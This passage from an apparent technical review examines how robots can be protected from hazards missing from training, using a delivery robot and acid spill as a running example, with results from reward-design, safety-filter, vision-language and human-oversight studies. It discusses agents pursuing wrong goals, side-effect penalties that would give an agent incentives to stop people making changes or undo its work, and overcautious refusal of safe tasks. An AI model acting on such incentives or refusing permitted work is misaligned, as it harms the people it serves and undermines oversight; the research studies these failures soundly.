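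Suppose the program assigns probability p to acid having a penalty of 20 and 1 − p to acid being harmless. Crossing has an average regret of 19.6p, because it is a mistake only if acid is harmful. The detour has an average regret of 0.4(1 − p), because it wastes four steps only if acid is harmless. At p = 50%, the average regrets are 9.8 for crossing and 0.2 for the detour. The detour is the best compromise, and because it still has some regret, the building has some value as a place for a demonstration. At p = 0, crossing has no regret, so the value is 0 again.

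The expert would then take the detour and reveal that something is wrong with the short route. In one of the paper's experiments, an expert walked through mazes with three goal squares and patches of lava, and the program didn't know where the goals or the lava were. After three mazes chosen in this way, the program had located every goal and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze would have shown only the nearest goal.

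This does bring in knowledge of the hazard from the expert. It requires a set of environments that includes acid, a program that allows for the possibility that acid is harmful, and an expert who recognizes it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but their guarantee covers changes in how the world responds to actions, not new kinds of hazard.

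### Several candidate goals

Another remedy for a wrong goal is to keep several candidate goals and let a person choose. In *CoinRun*, a paper on the game of that name, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. From this, a proprietary algorithm called ACE produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. The idea is to show a person one picture for each candidate and ask which is correct. The researchers trained the agent further on the chosen candidate, then tested it on 50,000 levels.

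| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two candidates, with no human choice | 65.4% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.7% |

For the delivery robot, the candidates might be "reach the parcel" and "reach the blue door". A person's choice between them would help B but not A, because both candidates give acid the same reward as clean floor. The method would help A only if one candidate penalized acid and another didn't. The exploration might make that possible, since the robot would record images of acid, but the algorithm would still have to produce a candidate that penalizes it. If it did, the averaging agent would be safe even without a human answer, because an even split between penalties of 20 and 0 gives an average of 10, far more than the 0.4 needed to make the robot take the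 detour.

### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the human with GPT-4 Turbo. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through, they paused training, gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the output included the point that the training mazes didn't separate the cheese from its location.

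The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had the model compare pairs of runs. They fitted a reward function to its preferences and used that to finish training in the original mazes. They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear during training, and performance on new mazes improved for seven of them. It didn't improve when the cheese was always in the corner itself, because the two goals were then indistinguishable in training. The model was right 77% of the time about whether a run reached the cheese, but solved only 10% of mazes itself.

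Of the remedies for wrong goals, this one is the most likely to supply knowledge of acid without a human expert, because a language model's training text covers acid and the robot's demonstrations don't. One of the model's published answers mentioned new obstacles, and punishments that might exist in a different setting. The researchers set these suggestions aside because they were studying the location of the cheese. To protect A, someone would have to act on such a suggestion by building a level with acid and having the model compare runs through the acid with runs around it. If the model preferred the runs around it, the fitted reward would penalize acid.

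Feedback from a judge model might not help with unseen hazards. In the HazardArena tests, the judge model missed every property hazard. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) found safety deficiencies in sixteen vision-language models it tested on recognizing and responding to physical risks. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes agents that overlook risks when they concentrate on the task and see too many when they put safety first. A robot trained on such feedback could therefore cross acid or refuse to cross a safe carpet.

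### More practice and better predictions

Remedies for weak skills rely on the objective being right. Varied practice teaches C to handle wet floors because its cost function already penalizes hitting glass. Practice doesn't teach A to avoid acid, because its cost function has no penalty for acid. Gao and colleagues likewise say that the results of SafeVLA, which trains robots under cost constraints, don't establish safety against hazards outside its tests.

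Another remedy is to improve the robot's model of how the world responds to its actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined runs from such a model, which avoids risky exploration in the real world. It notes that most earlier model-based methods for safe reinforcement learning use predefined costs. A better model can then predict more accurately that A will be standing in acid in three steps, but the predefined cost of standing there is still 0.

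*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, argues that better prediction can even make things worse, because it helps an agent with a wrong reward model pursue the wrong goal more competently. This holds for A when the acid lies on the shortest route. Suppose A compares the two routes with a bell-shaped random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The acid route is better by 0.4 on the learned objective, so A chooses it about 66% of the time and otherwise takes the detour by mistake. If a better model cuts the standard deviation to 0.2, A chooses the acid route about 98% of the time, and its average true regret rises from 12.8 to 19.2.

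But there are two cases in which better prediction would help A:

- **The acid is off the shortest route.** A has no attraction to acid, unlike B, which seeks out blue doors. A more accurate robot would then be less likely to stray into the spill.
- **The acid interferes with the delivery.** Suppose acid stops the robot before it reaches the parcel in a fraction q of crossings. The acid route then scores about 9.4 − 10q, which is below the detour's 9.0 if q is above 4%. A model that predicted these breakdowns would make A go around, with no penalty for acid at all.

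The second case matters in practice because many hazards that damage a robot also stop it from working. But the protection covers only harm that reduces the reward. If the acid splashes a bystander, or ruins the wheels a week later when the objective covers only today's parcel, A has no reason to avoid the acid even if it predicts the harm perfectly.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that better judgement of targets reduces both kinds of failure. This is a partial counterexample to Ngo and colleagues. But such judgement wouldn't change A's behaviour, because the parcel is a valid target and the robot can reach it.

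### Learning from costs during use

A robot might also learn about acid after it arrives in the new building. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to adapt to a new task without any change to their networks. The policy receives a record of earlier states, actions, rewards and costs as part of its input, along with the remaining cost budget. Pretraining on many tasks teaches it to use this record. The objective is to earn as much reward as possible over a series of runs, subject to a limit on every run:

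expected cost of run k ≤ δ, for every k

Here δ is the budget, which the user can change at any time. During pretraining, the SCARED method adds a penalty only for runs that exceed the budget, so it doesn't penalize runs that were already safe.

In one test, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. It senses only its own position and finds obstacles by stepping on them, which incurs a cost of 1 each time. The obstacles were mostly near the centre in pretraining and near the edges in the test. Over successive runs, the agent earned more reward and incurred less cost. The same happened with simulated robots, and agents explored more boldly when they had larger cost budgets. Two comparison methods that did update their networks during the test did not adapt as safely.

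Whether this would help A depends on where the cost signal comes from. If A computes the cost with its learned function, each crossing adds another 0 to the record, which is evidence that acid is safe. If the signal comes from an outside source, such as a corrosion sensor, the first crossing could show a cost of 20 and the robot could take the detour from then on. Over 100 trips, a single crossing adds about 0.2 to the average regret per trip.

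That would be acceptable only if the robot and everyone near it survived the first crossing. In the grid test, the agent had a budget of between 1 and 10 per run, so it could discover at least one obstacle by hitting it and stay within budget. One step into acid, at a cost of 20, would exceed even the largest budget. The method suits hazards that give a mild warning first, such as a floor that becomes more slippery towards the middle of a spill, provided that something registers the warning as a cost. Moeini and colleagues list available cost signals as a requirement and caution that unmodelled hazards still pose a risk.

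## What protects an agent from a hazard absent from its training?

Agent A's cost function returns 0 for acid, although nothing in its training supports that number. To keep A out of the acid on its first visit, engineers could make it uncertain about the penalty, have it avoid whatever is unfamiliar, connect it to a model whose training text covered acid, or discourage it from causing lasting changes of any kind. All of these methods will also keep A away from some harmless things, so it helps to work out how much caution is worthwhile.

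### How likely does harm have to be?

Let p be the probability that an unfamiliar surface carries acid's penalty of 20, and suppose that it is otherwise harmless. On average, the short route scores 9.4 − 20p and the detour scores 9.0. The detour is better when

20p > 0.4, or p > 0.02

Even if A thinks there is only a 1-in-50 chance that the surface is dangerous, that is enough reason to take four extra steps, because the damage would be much worse than the delay.

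The threshold is the cost of the alternative divided by the penalty, so it rises with the length of the detour:

| Alternative to crossing | Cost | Chance of harm above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Detour of 4 extra steps | 0.4 | 2% |
| Detour of 20 extra steps | 2.0 | 10% |
| Detour of 60 extra steps | 6.0 | 30% |
| Staying parked | 9.4 | 47% |

A robot scores 0 if it parks and 9.4 if it crosses a harmless surface. It can always park, so the threshold never rises above 47%.

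If most unfamiliar surfaces are harmless, p may fall below the lowest of these thresholds. For example, if one in 100 is harmful, a robot that always takes the four-step detour loses 40 points per 100 surfaces to avoid 20 points of damage. If one in 20 is harmful, the robot loses an average of 1.0 point per crossing, which justifies a four-step detour but not a 20-step one.

All of this assumes that the average outcome is the right criterion and 20 the right penalty. With a penalty of 200, the threshold for the short detour drops to 0.2%. A robot under a strict zero budget shouldn't cross at any p above 0.

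### Uncertainty about the objective

Inverse reward design gives a robot reason to doubt its stated reward in situations its designer didn't anticipate. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and avoiding grass where possible, but once deployed, the robot meets lava. The reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

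Inverse reward design instead reads her reward as a clue to what she wants on the maps she had in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she truly values on those maps. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate for the true reward:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w lists the true weight of each terrain, P(w) is how plausible those weights were beforehand, and φ is the average amount of each terrain on the routes that the written reward produces in training. The number β is higher for a more skilled designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

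Now separate lava from the rest:

w·φ = w_dirt φ_dirt + w_grass φ_grass + w_target φ_target + w_lava φ_lava

No training map contains lava, so φ_lava is 0 and the last term vanishes whatever w_lava is. The same happens in every term of Z(w), because no other reward could have led the robot over lava either. The lava weight therefore appears only in P(w). If P(w) treats it as independent of the other weights, then

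P(w_lava | written reward) = P(w_lava)

The robot has learned about dirt and grass but is as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. If P(w) linked the terrains, for example by assuming that most surfaces have similar weights, evidence about grass would shift the estimate for lava. A's demonstrations leave the robot just as uncertain about acid. One version of the method even treats the written reward as if it were a set of β demonstrations.

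Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. Planning for the average reward is the same as planning with the average weight. If A considers every acid penalty from −20 (a bonus) to 20 equally likely, the average is 0 and A crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate weights and pick the route with the best worst case:

maximize over routes: min over sampled w of (score of the route under w)

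With ten sampled penalties, A takes the detour if at least one is above 0.4, which happens in all but about one in 840 attempts.

This rule doesn't weight the worst case by its probability. Suppose the prior puts a 1% chance on a penalty of 20 and 99% on no penalty, so that crossing is better on average. A sample of ten candidates includes a harmful one about 10% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost always does. A's caution would then depend on the sample size, a technical setting unrelated to how much reward A loses by taking the detour.

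### Tests of inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. With the method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for lava.

They then removed the indicator, which is closer to A's situation. Each terrain now produced its own pattern across 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that gave lava's pattern a low value fitted the training terrain as well as the one she wrote. The robot did worse when a classifier first had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot can only be uncertain about acid if its inputs differ between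 acid and clean floor.

The caution also applies to unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, the simple weighted sums they used might not include such a candidate.

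Later versions reduce the uncertainty by asking questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that books flights. Its user would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this preference because the best flight in training, at $7, is a daytime one. The original method learns only that she likes the $7 flight. The active version asks her to choose between a reward that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals the missing preference. In tests with simulated answers, as few as five small questions of this kind led to lower regret in new environments than the original method.

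The question works because some training flights were overnight. In A's source building, no penalty for acid would change any route, so comparing routes there could never reveal such a penalty. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore has the questions asked about the environments where the robot works. The robot stores the environments it meets, a person answers questions about each batch, and the robot carries its updated beliefs into the next batch. In a test on 12 × 12 grids, each of six batches introduced terrain features absent from the earlier ones. The robot needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

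Until the answers arrive, a cautious planner has to protect the robot. Liampas found that when the robot had the least information, this planner roughly halved the uncertainty about the reward of its routes. However, the robot also tended to stay near its starting point instead of pursuing its goal, a problem known as "blindness to success".

### Avoiding the unfamiliar

A robot can also be cautious by treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe, which requires no list of candidate penalties. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds this into a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones.

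The filter uses a *world model*, which compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. These predictions can be badly wrong outside the model's training data. In one example, a simulated car drives towards a forbidden region that the data never covered. As soon as the car enters it, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

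The remedy has four steps:

1. Several networks learn to predict the next internal state from the same data. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little.
2. The program measures their disagreement, u. The measure leaves out ordinary randomness, such as a block that could fall either way, because the networks can agree that an outcome is random.
3. It sets a threshold ε using familiar runs held back from training, so that few of them exceed it.
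4. It treats any prediction with u above ε as a failure and works out which actions still leave a way to avoid both known failures and these unfamiliar ones.

The combined safety margin is

margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ(z) is negative if the internal state z is a known failure, and κ is a positive constant. A negative margin counts as a failure. Planning ahead, in step 4, matters because a robot that merely notices it is somewhere strange may no longer be able to stop.

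In a test with the simulated car, the training data consisted of 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden region. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, but raising the threshold ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it caught to 43%.

A harder task asked a simulated robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

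| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with ordinary randomness counted as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures prevented about a third of the remaining accidents but left more runs unfinished. The filter also reduced collapses when a real robot arm replayed 50 movement sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower.

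It's less clear that the filter would stop A. In the car test, the unfamiliar region was also the forbidden one, so a filter that refused everything new was unlikely to make a mistake. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't ensure that the filter will catch unfamiliar dangers. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during use, and an acid spill could easily count as one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter's caution during use by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes. But if acid makes the wheels slip, A would get its first bad prediction only once it was on the acid.

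### Staying close to the demonstrations

Caution can also enter during training. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, modify Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action. A second network estimates the probability d that a state resembles the expert's demonstrations. The reward for each step becomes a blend:

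d × (task reward) + (1 − d) × log d

If d is 0.01 on acid, each step there scores about −4.6, which far outweighs the 0.4 that A gains from the short route. The method also keeps the estimated value of unfamiliar states low by comparing those states with demonstrated ones.

The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. None of the demonstrations broke a safety rule. They then compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that ignored safety:

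| Task | Reward, ordinary | Cost, ordinary | Reward, cautious | Cost, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 70.1 |
| Push an object | 1.5 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 57.2 |

The method cut cost by about 30% on the first task and by more than 75% on the others. Much of this reduction came at the expense of task performance, and the agent's reward was negative on the last two tasks. The agent matched the human demonstrators' reward only on the circling task, where its cost was still above their 0. These figures are averages over three training runs, whose results varied widely on the button task.

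The hazards in these tests were present during training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new one appears. The policy no longer uses the network that computes d after training, so nothing would penalize A for entering acid in a new building. The method could help if A trained in a building with acid that no demonstration crossed. Nobody would need to know that acid is harmful, but A would also learn to avoid carpet if no demonstration crossed it.

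### Unfamiliar doesn't mean dangerous

All these methods use unfamiliarity, in one form or another, as a stand-in for danger. The two often go together, but all four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | Clean, dry floor | Clear acid that looks like a puddle of water |
| Looks unfamiliar | Carpet | Bright green acid |

A robot that avoids anything unfamiliar will avoid harmless carpet if it was never trained on carpet, but it won't avoid a puddle of clear acid that looks like familiar water. Better novelty detection won't fix this, because even a perfect detector would classify the carpet as new and the puddle as familiar.

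Sensors can fail to detect a danger at all. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) discusses a cooking robot that has to avoid overheating but has only colour images, in which a hot pan may look the same as a cold one. The paper proposes training with data from additional kinds of sensor, so that the model can at least represent what its images leave uncertain.

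*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports that a model can also give a safe and an unsafe state the same internal representation, so the safety filter has to classify both the same way. The paper compares three designs, and the one with a separate network trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. Someone has to provide those labels, though, and nobody has labelled acid for A. Seo and colleagues found a related problem in their car test. A detector missed 44% of unsafe states when it relied only on how unusual the predicted state was, because the world model tends to turn strange situations into familiar-looking ones.

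Familiar things can be dangerous in combination. A robot may have seen thousands of coffee cups and laptops but never seen what happens when coffee spills on a laptop.

### Hazard knowledge from vision-language models

One way to tell acid from carpet is to ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) reports a robot that used a vision-language model to read a sign warning of road works ahead. It marked the gravel path as high risk, detoured across the grass, and returned to the path after a second sign announced the end of the works. A comparison robot that used only the shapes around it walked into the construction site. It also stepped on the leg of a mannequin that the first robot identified as human and avoided.

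Several systems turn the model's output into numbers for a planner. *CATNAV* (2026) prompts the model to list the objects in an image and rate the risk of each from 0 to 1. The prompt also describes the robot's body, because a step that stops a wheeled robot may not stop one with legs. To save time, the system reuses old scores until the scene looks different enough, which could be a weakness if a new hazard resembles something already in view.

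The numbers may also be hard to interpret. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a model gave a cardboard box a caution score of 0.357, one person 0.513, and three people across the robot's path 0.607. The order is sensible, but the scores aren't probabilities of harm, so A couldn't compare them with its 2% threshold without further calibration.

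*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) deals with dangerous combinations of objects. A model receives an instruction and an image, and first decides whether to reject the task, as it would if told to put a metal cup in a microwave. If it accepts the task, it names pairs of objects and the position to avoid, such as "cup above laptop". A program then locates both objects in three dimensions, marks the space above the laptop as risky, and steers the cup around that space.

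They compared an ordinary written prompt with a fixed menu of safety functions from which the model had to choose. The table gives the results for five of their seven models:

| Model | Hazards missed, prompt | Tasks wrongly rejected, prompt | Hazards missed, menu | Tasks wrongly rejected, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 0% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
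| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 79.8% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 10.9% | 23.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 25.6% | 60.3% | 9.3% |

The best of these would be very useful to A. But the scenes showed well-known household hazards, and the results depended heavily on how the models were asked. With the menu, GPT-4o stopped rejecting safe tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed many more hazards.

Naming a hazard also doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid it. With GPT-4o as the model, a simulated arm completed the three tasks with avoidable hazards safely in 80%, 60% and 58% of runs, compared with 0%, 10% and 0% for plain obstacle avoidance. On a real arm, the system succeeded safely in all five runs with the laptop and four of five with a dripping steak, while plain obstacle avoidance succeeded safely in one of five runs for each.

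Results are much weaker when the model has to judge a moving scene. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on recordings from robots moving around people and obstacles. The models had to label each of 34,912 frames safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. No configuration recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

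The "potentially unsafe" label was more informative, but the timing was poor. For the configuration with the most usable warnings, the 86 unsafe events divided as follows, when the researchers accepted warnings up to five seconds ahead of the last moment to stop:

- 19 had a warning at a useful time.
- 49 had one too early.
- 11 had one too late.
- 7 had none.

These models weren't the strongest available, and the dangers were mostly near-collisions rather than unknown substances. A spill stays where it is, so an early warning about it would do less harm than an early warning about a pedestrian who then walks away. Even so, a model that can name hazards in a still picture may not be able to supervise a moving robot. A separate model can also have its own blind spots, as Chen and colleagues found with their judge.

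### When broad warnings cost too much

Asking a model for everything that might go wrong tends to produce a long list. Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Fool Me Twice*, queried models every four seconds during 40-second episodes in which a single object disturbed the robot. The models listed 30 to 40 potential hazards per episode, so fewer than 5% of the warnings named the actual cause. (Some of the other objects may have been dangerous too, but they did no harm in that episode.)

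Such warnings are useful only if the detour is short enough. If one warning in 33 is right, the chance of harm after a warning is about 3%. That is above A's 2% threshold for a four-step detour and far below the 10% threshold for a 20-step one.

A more selective model would help. Suppose that 1% of unfamiliar surfaces are harmful, and that the model flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged surface is harmful is then 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, compared with about 0.1% for an unflagged one. A could then ignore most carpets and still take the short detour around most spills.

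Wide avoidance zones around suspected hazards can block a robot completely in a narrow space. Ravie and colleagues tested a wheeled robot 0.4 metres wide in a corridor 2.5 metres wide. One method drew zones with a radius of 0.75 to 2.5 metres, which left the robot no way through.

Their alternative queries a model for the cause only after something disturbs the robot. The best model's answers to this more specific question were right 85.7% of the time. The robot stores the cause, learns how far its effect extends, and later plans around similar objects. In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and open windows, drones that learned this way survived 81.8% of trials, compared with 59.1% for drones with broad advance warnings and 40.9% for drones that only avoided obstacles.

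Like learning from costs during use, this method suits hazards that do little harm the first time, such as gusts of air. The robot also needs to see the cause. It seems sensible to warn the robot in advance about hazards that could destroy it or injure someone, and let it learn about the rest from experience, but Ravie and colleagues didn't test this combination.

The robot's map should not record "no warning" as "safe", whichever method supplies the warnings. *SAFARI* (2026) describes an inspection robot that distinguishes regions with evidence of a hazard, regions it has checked and found clear, and regions where its observations are inconclusive. The robot counts a place as clear only if it could have detected a hazard of the relevant size there. A cost function that returns 0 for both clean floor and acid does not distinguish the last two kinds of region.

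### Penalties for side effects

The remaining approach penalizes the robot for changing the world in ways its task doesn't require, even if no one has labeled those changes harmful. Liampas describes a version by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes deviations from a baseline, using a measure of which states are still reachable.

This approach could help A because ruined wheels put much of the building out of reach. If the penalty is 10 times the share of the building that A can no longer reach, losing access to 5% adds a penalty of 0.5, enough to make the four-step detour worthwhile. The penalty would work even if the damage appeared only after today's delivery.

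Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the building as A first found it, A gains by stopping other people from making changes. If the baseline is what would have happened had A done nothing, A may gain by undoing its own work, such as by taking the parcel back after delivering it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes some of these incentives, but it can miss effects that appear later. The job also requires some irreversible changes, such as breaking the seal on a parcel.

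A more basic problem with unseen hazards is that a penalty on lost options still requires the agent to predict what acid does, even though the agent no longer needs to know that acid is bad. If A's world model was trained without acid and treats it as clean floor, it predicts no damage to the wheels, so the side-effect penalty for crossing is also 0.

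## When does asking a person for help work?

A person who knows about acid can tell A to go around it, direct B to the parcel, or take over C's steering on a wet floor. Help can therefore provide knowledge of a missing hazard, a corrected goal or a skilled action. A person can also tell acid from carpet, which automatic safety filters have trouble doing. But the robot has to ask before it causes harm, and A has no obvious reason to ask about a floor that its cost function rates as harmless.

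### What is an answer worth?

Let p again be the probability that an unfamiliar surface carries acid's penalty of 20, and let q be the cost of asking, which covers the delay and the person's time. If the person always answers correctly, A crosses when the surface is harmless and takes the detour when it isn't. On average, asking scores

(1 − p) × 9.4 + p × 9.0 − q = 9.4 − 0.4p − q

Crossing without asking scores 9.4 − 20p, and the detour scores 9.0. At p = 0.1, crossing scores 7.4 and asking scores 9.36 − q, so asking is the best choice if q is below 0.36.

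That is a low price, equal to less than four steps of driving, because a short detour is already cheap. An answer is worth more when the alternative to crossing costs more:

| Alternative to crossing, at p = 0.1 | Best score without asking | Score with a free answer | Asking is best if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour of 4 extra steps | 9.0 | 9.36 | 0.36 |
| Detour of 20 extra steps | 7.4 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
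| Detour of 60 extra steps | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Staying parked | 7.4 | 8.46 | 1.06 |

The person's answer is worth most when the detour is 20 steps, because at p = 0.1 crossing and taking that detour score the same, and A has no other way to choose between them. If A remembers the answer and passes the same puddle on 100 trips, asking once is worth up to 36 points, even with the short detour.

At p = 0, however, asking scores 9.4 − q and crossing scores 9.4. A robot that accepts its cost function's value of 0 for acid will therefore never ask, no matter how small q is, so it needs some other signal that it should ask.

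### Learning where to ask

One option is to learn from feedback when the agent needs help. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. When the car meets an ambulance on a real road, it confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over. More practice in the simulator wouldn't help, because the car's inputs are the same with and without the ambulance.

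They use "blind spot" more broadly than this report has so far, to mean any region where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world. All three delivery robots would have blind spots in this sense. The method deals with one cause, a feature missing from the agent's inputs. A situation counts as a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent.

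An overseer gives the agent a limited amount of feedback, and a classifier learns from it to estimate how likely each situation is to be a blind spot. The classifier can make this estimate for situations without feedback only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For example, a self-driving car may not recognize ambulances but may register that a vehicle is unusually large, which the classifier could use to predict the blind spot.

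The feedback contains two kinds of noise:

- **State representation noise** arises because the overseer sees more than the agent does. The overseer may approve of driving on ten times, when there was no ambulance, and object the eleventh time, when there was. All eleven labels attach to what the agent takes for one situation. A single objection proves that it is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it is safe.
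- **Action mismatch noise** arises when the overseer demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent. If the overseer brakes where the agent would have changed lanes, both actions may be fine. An agent that treats every difference as a danger will ask too often.

The program estimates how unreliable the labels are before it trains the classifier. It then includes extra copies of the rare blind spots in the training data so that the classifier doesn't learn to classify everything as safe.

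The researchers tested this in two simple games. In Catcher, an agent moves a paddle and learns to stay under falling fruit. In the target task, some fruit is bad, but the agent can't see which, and it loses 100 points for being directly under bad fruit. In FlappyBird, an agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high until it has to swoop down. In the target task, some pipes are copper, but the agent can't see which, and it loses 100 points for flying high near a low copper pipe.

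The overseer was a program that had the best policy for the target task. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only serious mistakes. The overseer gave feedback in one of three main ways. With *corrections*, the agent played and the overseer stopped it before an unacceptable action. With *demonstrations*, the overseer played and the agent marked every difference from its own choice as a possible blind spot. With *reviewed demonstrations*, the overseer also reviewed those differences and cleared the acceptable ones.

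These are the FlappyBird results when the agent asked for the best action wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot:

| When the agent asks | Reward, strict overseer | Steps with a question | Reward, lenient overseer | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Never | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| As learned from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| As learned from demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
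| As learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |

With the lenient overseer, corrections recovered 58% of the difference between never asking and always asking, though the agent asked on only 14% of steps. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking, although they contained more accurate labels than the unreviewed ones.

This happened because the labels covered only positions from the demonstrations. A good pilot flies low towards a copper pipe from the start, so the demonstrations include the safe approach but not the dangerous positions high above it. At the start of the approach, the agent would have flown a little higher than the pilot. The lenient overseer accepted this because the bird could still come down in time. The classifier therefore learned that the early positions were safe, but nothing about the dangerous ones that followed. The agent didn't ask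 for help, kept flying high and incurred the penalty.

Without the review, the agent wrongly treated the early differences as dangerous, but this made it ask for help while there was still time. Corrections worked even better because they followed the agent's own flight and showed where it was about to go wrong.

This explains why the agent's few questions helped so little, but not why it scored 57 points below an agent that never asked. That gap may be due to chance, or occasional expert actions may have left the bird in positions that the agent's own policy handled badly.

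Catcher shows the same pattern. A good player stays away from bad fruit, so reviewed demonstrations contain no labels for situations near it. The researchers scored the classifiers from 0 to 1 on how well they found blind spots without false alarms. When the overseer was lenient, classifiers trained on corrections scored 0.52 on situations that had received no feedback, while those trained on reviewed demonstrations scored 0.15.

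Reviewed demonstrations could fail for A in the same way. If an expert takes the detour from the start, a reviewer might correctly judge that A's first step towards the acid would have been harmless. A would then learn that it doesn't need to ask for help there.

### Having someone watch every step

Until an agent has learned when to ask for help, a person has to watch it and correct it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame of an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would lead to a forbidden outcome. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

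In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple, the agents learned to play well without causing any. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in many ways, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but didn't stop. The blocking network also worked in Pong with other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An agent that received a large penalty for forbidden outcomes, but that nobody blocked, still caused them occasionally, because its network lost what it had learned about how bad they were unless it repeated them.

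This approach would protect A even though A would not ask for help. It requires a person who recognizes acid and an environment slow enough for that person to step in. It also takes a lot of labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

### Asking when the agent is unsure

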